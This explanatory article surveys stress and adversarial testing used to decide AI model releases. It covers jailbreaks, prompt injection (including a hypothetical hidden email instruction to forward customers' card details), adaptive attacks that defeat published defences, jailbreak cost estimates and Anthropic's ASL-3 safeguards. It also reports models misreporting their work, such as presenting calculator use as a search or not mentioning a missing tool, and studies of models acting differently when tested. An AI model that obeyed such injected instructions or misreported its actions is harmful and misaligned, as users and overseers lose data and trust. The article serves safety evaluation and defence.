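# Stress and adversarial testing as release criteria for AI models

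## How AI models are tested before release

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and often outside testers look for ways the model fails. Most of these models are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train them to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Because no one writes the resulting behaviour line by line, testers cannot check it by reading code and have to run the model and examine its output.

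Nobody can test an AI model on every possible input, so testing ends with a list of the weaknesses it found and an unknown number that it missed. Somebody at the company then has to decide whether the known weaknesses are a reason to hold the model back.

### The model and the system around it

A model turns an input, usually text, into an output. Customers use a larger system that includes the model, the instructions the developer places before every conversation, the tools the model can call (such as a search engine, an email account, or a program that runs code), the rules about who gets an account, and software that monitors traffic. A safeguard is any measure in that system meant to prevent harmful output or action. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. They put others around it, such as a classifier, which is a separate and usually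 smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. OpenAI describes its approach as layered, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and work outside the live conversation to detect and disrupt abuse.

Test results can depend heavily on whether testers attacked the model alone or the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September 2026, gives results for attacks on the model alone and warns that they measure only one layer of protection. It also describes a test in which models did office tasks on a computer with vague instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0%. When testers added a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 7.4%, with no change to the model. Astra's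 overall rate of bad outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% under the same policy, so a safeguard that greatly improves one model's behavior may do little for its successor.

Developers also run capability assessments. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, these establish whether a model has abilities that could endanger public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers try to remove the model's refusals, which interfere with measuring those abilities. The results show how much harm could follow if the model's safeguards failed. Developers use the tests described below to assess whether the safeguards will fail.

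### Tests with no attacker

In a stress test, testers run a model under harder conditions than normal use, without assuming an attacker. In an adversarial test, a person or an automated system deliberately searches for inputs that make the model or its safeguards fail. Ordinary users will eventually encounter the failures that appear under stress, whereas adversarial failures happen only when someone tries to cause them.

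In the simplest stress tests, testers misspell a question, translate it, rephrase it or put it in an unfamiliar format, and compare the answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several wordings for each question in capability tests, since results from a single wording may reflect that wording more than the model's knowledge. Testers can also break something the model relies on. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Such tests take few resources, but they only cover the alterations and breakdowns that testers thought of.

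Long conversations bring out faults that single questions miss. A model may answer properly at first and give way after a user has shifted the context bit by bit. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic made this argument in a paper of November 2026, which criticised single-prompt tests and refusal rates as guides to real behaviour. There is some evidence that the choice of format changes the verdict. Conley and Chang (2026), of the network company Cisco, ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks over several turns against 15 commercial models, and the two methods ranked the models in different orders. (Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in such results, though the finding is unsurprising.)

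OpenAI tests long conversations about mental health and self-harm by having a program play the user and adapt to the model's replies. Graders check every reply, whereas older tests checked only the last one. OpenAI describes the simulated users as realistic yet adversarial, so the test falls between stress testing and adversarial testing. OpenAI built the cases around known weak spots, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday use.

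Load tests concern the system more than the model. Testers send heavy traffic and measure delays, timeouts and errors. If a classifier that checks replies takes too long, the system has to either hold back the reply or send it unchecked, and a developer will want to know which before release. Load tests don't measure how good the classifier's judgements are.

### Tests with an attacker

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two very common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps working through the many exchanges a harmful project would take, rather than one that produces a single toxic remark. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden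 in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the system act against its user's wishes. The user is therefore usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Reusing an attack that somebody has already found takes the least effort, so after each change to a model or its safeguards, testers can rerun a fixed set of old attacks and count how many still work. Software engineers call this a regression test, because it catches old faults that have come back. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cyber harms, all written by attacker models. Half came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks it saw in training. OpenAI points out that the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models,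 so those models score badly by construction and comparisons with them need care. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) classifies them that way.

Automated attack search replaces the list with a program, usually another language model, that writes an attack, reads the reply and revises the attack. OpenAI scored Astra by its worst case against such attackers, so the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. A program can try far more variations than a human team, but it may get stuck on one family of tricks. The results also depend on the grader, often a third model, which can mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one or the reverse.

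Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or automated attackers imitate a real opponent. Expert red teamers try whatever works, including role play, misleading instructions and patient repetition, and they can judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a piece of malicious code would really help anyone. The Frontier Model Forum rates expert red teaming as stronger evidence than automated tests, which run quickly but often give an incomplete picture. However, it is slow and expensive. A few people working for a few weeks will miss things, and if they find nothing, it is hard to know whether the system was strong or they had too little time.

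Bug bounties bring in more testers by paying outsiders for the flaws they report, and public contests do the same with prizes. Gray Swan (2025), a company that specialises in attacking AI models, ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to push 22 models into 44 specific harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 attempts, roughly 3%, succeeded. Success rates can vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to attack to 11.4% for the easiest. The number of successes can exceed the number of separate flaws because contestants can reuse a trick that works. Contestants also concentrate on the targets that offer prizes.

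Outside institutes are independent and may have more time to test. Davies, whose team at the AI Security Institute has tested systems from most of the leading developers, reports a 100% success rate in attacking frontier models, though the attacks have become much harder to build. If every system eventually fails, the effort needed to break it is a more useful measure than pass or fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

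Some outsiders now work in the developer's offices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, from November 2026, describes an agreement that gives Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each needs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These engagements go deeper than attacks from outside, but they require the developer to grant access.

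### Simulated deployment

Adversarial methods can show that a failure is possible, but they are poor at estimating how often it will happen among ordinary users. Simulated deployment, which uses no attacker, is meant to estimate that rate.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind is. After release, the team repeats the measurement on real traffic and compares the results with its estimates. This comparison is the best part of the method, since few safety tests produce a forecast that anyone can later check.

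The forecasts so far have been useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues looked at misbehaviours whose real frequency changed by half or more after a release. In the 13 cases where they could compare methods, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for a minor deception in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The team attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

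According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying old conversations with a new model cannot catch failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and red teaming remains necessary for those. Old conversations also contain only what past users tried, and people may use a more capable model differently. For models that act through tools, OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools' responses. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks this way and found about half as many serious flags as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that employees' use differs from the public's.

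Realism also matters because models can often tell when they are being tested. In the simulation study, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, and nearly 100% of conventional test items. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models in one set of safety tests at OpenAI did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, contrary to the worry that models behave well only when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong description lowered the score. Test scores can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use, and a developer who assumes they overstate it may adjust them in the wrong direction.

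### The states of a finding

A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or system that can lead to harm. Its severity is a grade for how bad that harm would be and how easily someone could cause it, although published scales differ in which factors they include. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop plans to let an AI assistant answer its email and look up orders. A tester emails the assistant an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward recent customers' card details to an outside address. The assistant forwards them. The team grades the flaw critical because anyone with an email account could use it and the customers would not notice. The finding can then be in one of four states.

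| State | What the team has done | Does the attack still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Confirmed the flaw and changed nothing yet | Yes |
| Partly mitigated | Added a classifier that blocks the tester's message but misses a translation of it | Sometimes |
| Fixed and retested | Cut the assistant off from card details, then tried the old attack and new variants | Not in any form the testers tried |
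| Knowingly accepted | Put the flaw before someone with authority, who agreed to release with it in place | Yes |

A team has to judge both how serious a finding's consequences are and whether the flaw has been repaired. The finding is resolved only when the team has fixed the flaw and retested it. A flaw that someone has taken responsibility for accepting is still unresolved. Fixing or accepting a flaw doesn't change its grade, such as "critical", because the grade describes what the attack did when the tester found it. A flaw with a low grade can also stay open permanently. If the assistant had known only the shop's opening hours, the same white text might have made it answer in rhyme, and the team could leave that unresolved for years without anyone minding.

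The repair in the table changed the system but not the model, which is as easy to misdirect as before. If a colleague later connects the assistant to the shop's bank account, the team will have a new critical finding caused by the same weakness.

### From finding to decision

Triage usually comes first, when someone reproduces the failure, merges duplicate reports and assigns a severity. Developers then choose a fix. Retraining is the most thorough option, but it takes time and may disturb other behaviour. Adding a classifier or removing a tool is quicker. Testers retest with the original attack and with variants, because a fix that stops only the reported wording does little, and they add the attack to the regression set. Safety reviewers then consider all the findings together and judge the residual risk.

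At a release gate, a condition that a model must meet before it moves to the next stage, the review feeds a decision. There are four possible outcomes:

- release to everyone;
- release with limits, for example to vetted customers only or with some functions switched off;
- delay until a fix is ready;
- cancellation.

Developers can set testing requirements for internal use as well as for public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, the company required a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely.

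Company policy determines who decides whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' published policies as they stood in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting a deployment. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. Google DeepMind's policy calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before release.

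Most of the policies state their criteria in words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently". xAI was unusual in setting a numerical limit, which required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions in a test set. Outsiders could check a figure like that much more easily than a judgement of acceptability, but a low answer rate on fixed questions is weak evidence that a determined attacker couldn't get the model to answer.

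### Critical flaws and Critical models

These policies also use the word "critical" in a second sense, which causes confusion. In the shop example it graded a flaw, but several developers use it to grade a model's abilities. METR documents OpenAI's Critical capability threshold, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds. At OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level if it could open up a new route to severe harm with no real precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

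GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The level describes Astra's abilities, so it would apply even if no one ever found a jailbreak. By contrast, the flaw in the shop's assistant would be critical even if the assistant ran on a small, old model with no dangerous abilities.

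## Experiments on what a passed test shows

A model can do well in its developer's tests and still fail in ordinary use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured this before chatbots became common, in simpler models that read images, medical scans, text and patient records (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). For each task, they trained several versions of a model that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The versions scored about equally on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Their scores differed more under stress tests.

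D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on its usual test. Which one it produces is more or less accidental, and the developer can't use the usual score to distinguish a sound version from one that has learned a misleading shortcut. Some of their stress tests compared results between groups of people. Others altered the data in a known way, or changed one input and checked whether the output changed when it shouldn't have. The versions lost different amounts on these tests, whereas they would all have lost about the same amount if the tests had only been harder than the usual one. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a retrained model with the same usual score needs testing again.

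Language models have a similar gap between single questions and conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split test questions from six tasks, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, much as people do when they haven't yet worked out what they want. Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole question at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The simulated user and the grading software made errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations the team inspected by hand, which is too few to explain a drop of 25 points.

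Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran the same conversations repeatedly and compared each model's best runs with its worst. The best runs were only slightly worse than the best runs on single questions, but the gap between best and worst was much wider. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then stick to it even when new information contradicted it. A tester who ran each conversation once could easily have seen a good run and recorded a pass.

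Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause, arguing that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. They report that a method that targets this misreading recovers much of the loss. If so, developers may be able to fix the problem without retraining the model, though the cause matters less for the release decision because users would get the wrong answer either way. The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, so the 25-point figure shouldn't be applied to current ones.

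AI systems do worse on safety tests when someone is trying to make them fail. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, graded 39 systems for safety and then for resistance to jailbreaks. Thirty-five scored lower on jailbreak resistance than on safety, six of them by two grades, and none scored higher.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How much worse the results are depends on whether the attacker can respond to the defence. Testers write a fixed attack in advance and run it unchanged. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and uses each failure to revise the next attempt.

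Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The developers had typically used lists of attacks that worked on earlier models, or general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets and no adjustment to the defence. For the retest, the team picked the method most likely to work against each defence and let the attackers, some of them programs and some people, learn from the results. The team checked successes by hand, because an attack program can learn to fool the software that scores it.

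The defences were of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's input to keep it on its intended task or make it refuse.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

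Eight of the twelve defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI system uses tools to do office tasks and encounters hidden instructions along the way. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model for every defense except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
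| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. In the Data Sentinel attacks, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

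PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, against 74% without it. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will block some attacks too, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their modest advantage if tuned to a tolerable rate of false alarms. MELON was easier to defeat when the search had information about how the defence worked. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that information and 95% with it.

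The result for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence is more worrying for anyone who relies on fixed attacks, because the fixed attack never succeeded while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Part of this gap comes from persistence, since the fixed test used a single template, whereas the search could send up to 800 queries and needed only one to work. But the median successful search took only 58 queries. GPT-5 Mini was still harder to break than the other models, with attack success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. The team expects a larger budget to raise these rates, though its automated attacks didn't demonstrate this.

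Collectively, people did better than the automated search. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The best single contestant to try all 29 broke 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people try. Most individual submissions failed. Against Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked, so a release report could truthfully describe the outcome as a 0.2% attack success rate or as a broken defence.

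Nasr and colleagues left out one type of defence, in which the system fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Their attacks would have failed against it in most of the scenarios, because hidden text cannot change a plan that already exists. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can decide what to do. They limit what an attacker gains by fooling the model, as does cutting the shop's assistant off from card details.

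### The arithmetic of a clean result

If testers run n independent trials of a system whose true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When they see none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, so testers cannot rule out that the system fails nearly once in every hundred uses.

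An attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system with this weakness would still pass the 300-trial test without a failure about 22% of the time. Even at 0.3% per attempt, the rate for the hardest model in Gray Swan's November contest, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 45%.

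Scale has a similar effect when nobody is attacking. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will occur about 100 times in 10 million. Testers would need roughly 300,000 clean trials to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 100,000. Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on their severity, which could range from embarrassing, for rude replies, to catastrophic, for usable weapons instructions.

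All these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. An adaptive attacker violates both assumptions, because each refusal gives the attacker information about the defence and the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. The attacker also looks for the weakest point, while the formula assumes random attempts. Zero successes in 80 trials, the number of AgentDojo scenarios in the retest, would give an upper bound of just under 4% on the success rate. For GPT-5 Mini, that would be a fair estimate for the one template, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker who writes a different one.

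The assumption can also make a system look weaker than it is. If a filter always blocks a message, sending it 200 times achieves no more than sending it once. In the AgentDojo tests, the automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Shared jailbreaks also violate the assumption. A system may go months without a serious failure and then have thousands in a day because somebody posted a working method online, so an average rate is a poor guide to when harm will occur.

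### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ordinary pass-or-fail testing doesn't measure how likely a model is to comply with a dangerous request. If the model refuses, the tester records a pass, although the same request might have succeeded on one try in fifty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team largely from Anthropic, uses these probabilities to estimate what will happen in a much larger deployment.

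They first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If n users each send one query, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Even if each query has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer across 30,000 independent queries is about 95%.

The difficulty is that the worst queries in a large deployment will probably be worse than any in the test. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

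log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how bad the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000 are, and the line gives an estimate for the worst 1 in 100,000.

For chemical and biological misuse, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst one among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety forecast. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer with no failures in 900 trials otherwise has only the rule of three, which cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a billion.

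Most of these forecasts predicted the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, a proxy that researchers can calculate without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and flagship models handle far more than that.

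The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues say they studied attackers who don't adapt. The method is therefore better suited to accidents among ordinary users, or to many unskilled people trying similar things, than to an expert working on one system. To assess the risk from an expert, a developer needs to know how much work a successful attack would take.

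### The cost of breaking a model

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, estimated how much an attack would cost. In July 2026 they compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They attacked all four through the developers' paid interfaces, so they tested the safeguards around each model as well as the model itself.

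The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software to combine them. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer, all of them fixed attacks. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 others, and if at least half succeeded again, it used all 72. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain, even if it failed in the other four.

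| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spend per jailbreak found at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The same techniques succeeded far more often when an expert combined them than when they were combined at random. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model. A failure rate measured with random attacks can therefore understate a skilled attacker's success rate by a factor of ten or more, even if the attacker never adapts.

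Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find a first universal jailbreak. Their estimate is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of combinations the attacker has to try and the number of attempts on each. The attacker tries a combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise runs it on 103 requests to check that it is reliable. The estimate gives less weight to near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose a system less than ten unrelated tricks do. In the four domains where the two weaker models broke, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the 8-request test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

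The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings the team tried, but the dollar amounts changed. Even the ranking of domains within a model can reverse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cyber and names that as its weakest domain. In the modelled estimate, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. Discounting near-duplicates and borderline successes may explain the reversal. A developer who wanted to use a minimum cost as a release gate would have to choose the formula before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one the model passed.

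For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is "more than $14,200", which comes from the rule of three. With no successes, the formula would give an infinite cost, so the team used the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Every model, including the two weak ones, has the same estimate in biology, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one system. It is also a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%, so 300,000 combinations could still work.

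The counts for the weaker models may be too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample and wrongly counted only 2% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. However, the team didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, or measure the capability gain, meaning what a successful attack gives the attacker beyond the tools already available. A cheap jailbreak is less serious if the instructions it yields are wrong or freely available. Price is also only one measure of effort. Davies reports the AI Security Institute's results in hours of expert work, which may be scarcer than money for a real attacker.

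### A minimum standard and its limits

FAR.AI used its test as the basis for a proposed minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, such that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure. Attackers can break a model that fails with methods that other companies' products already withstand.

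This makes the standard more useful for blocking a release than for approving one. A company whose model fails can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved, because competitors have solved it in products already on sale. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and Davies likewise attributes recent gains to targeted investment by companies, not to models becoming more capable. But the standard depends on what the industry has already achieved, so if every developer had weak safeguards, it would be easy to meet.

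The results give some support for layered safeguards. When the testers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked every one before the model began to answer. In biology, the systems around all four models blocked at least 80% at that stage, and biology was the only domain where no model had a universal jailbreak. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted universal jailbreaks in domains where its outer safeguards blocked few requests. Grok's progress between versions was uneven. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

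Nasr and colleagues are less hopeful about layered defenses. They found that adaptive attacks still got past several detectors used together, and they recommend detectors mainly for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The two findings are compatible, because the first version of the leaderboard tested fixed attacks in ordinary chat and didn't cover models that act through tools. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because of their cost, while acknowledging that they can be particularly effective against the strongest systems.

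AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result on the leaderboard, to help with cyberattacks. A release gate consisting only of the Minimal Standard would let such a model through.

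## Claude Opus 4 and the universal jailbreak standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, while expecting people to find new ways past its safeguards. Anthropic interpreted its release standard as requiring only that it be hard to get detailed help with weapons of mass destruction through a universal jailbreak.

The standard came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's protections to its abilities. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger measures against misuse and theft. It applies when a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when Anthropic can't show that the model is well short of that ability.

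Opus 4 fell into the uncertain group. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but adopted the standard as a precaution. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

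### Why only universal jailbreaks counted

Anthropic made its argument for release in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a partly redacted document that works much like a safety case. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that the most likely danger was an amateur whose project would take weeks or months and require dozens of answers from the model. Amateurs often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak is useful to them only if it works on most questions in the field and leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed.

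*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the main safeguard, illustrates this with a simple model. If a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. A real attacker could fill some of the gaps from textbooks.

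Anthropic's standard did not cover narrow jailbreaks or single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. At first, the company's new classifiers covered only biological weapons. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected to a similar choice in Anthropic's earlier tests. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest when an attacker already knows most of a process and lacks one or two steps.

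Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. It also can't rule out that an amateur could get a full plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It considered these cases less likely and set them aside. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the company keeps the details of its threat models private to avoid helping attackers.

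### The claim and the layers of defence

The policy required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related abilities. Anthropic saw no way to quantify this, since there are no good statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It interpreted the requirement as identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter interpretations that would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attack. When Anthropic first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company wanted to change that.

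This is a fairly generous reading. The policy's criterion for red teaming is that tests should show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently, and an obstacle can be significant without making success that unlikely.

Anthropic relied on several layers:

- Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Real-time classifiers check requests and replies and can stop a reply partway through.
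- Slower, more accurate classifiers look for jailbreaks after the event.
- A bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Staff vet customers who need the blocked material for legitimate work and exempt them from the classifiers.

Only training and the real-time classifiers can stop an attack while it is happening. The later checks, the bounty, and the contractors help Anthropic find successful attacks and repair the system. The exemptions reduce the harm to legitimate users, but an attacker could exploit them by impersonating a trusted customer or stealing their key.

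### The first bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic calls its real-time safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to produce many example requests and replies, and developers train the classifiers on those examples. In the original design, one classifier checked the request and another scored the reply as the model generated it.

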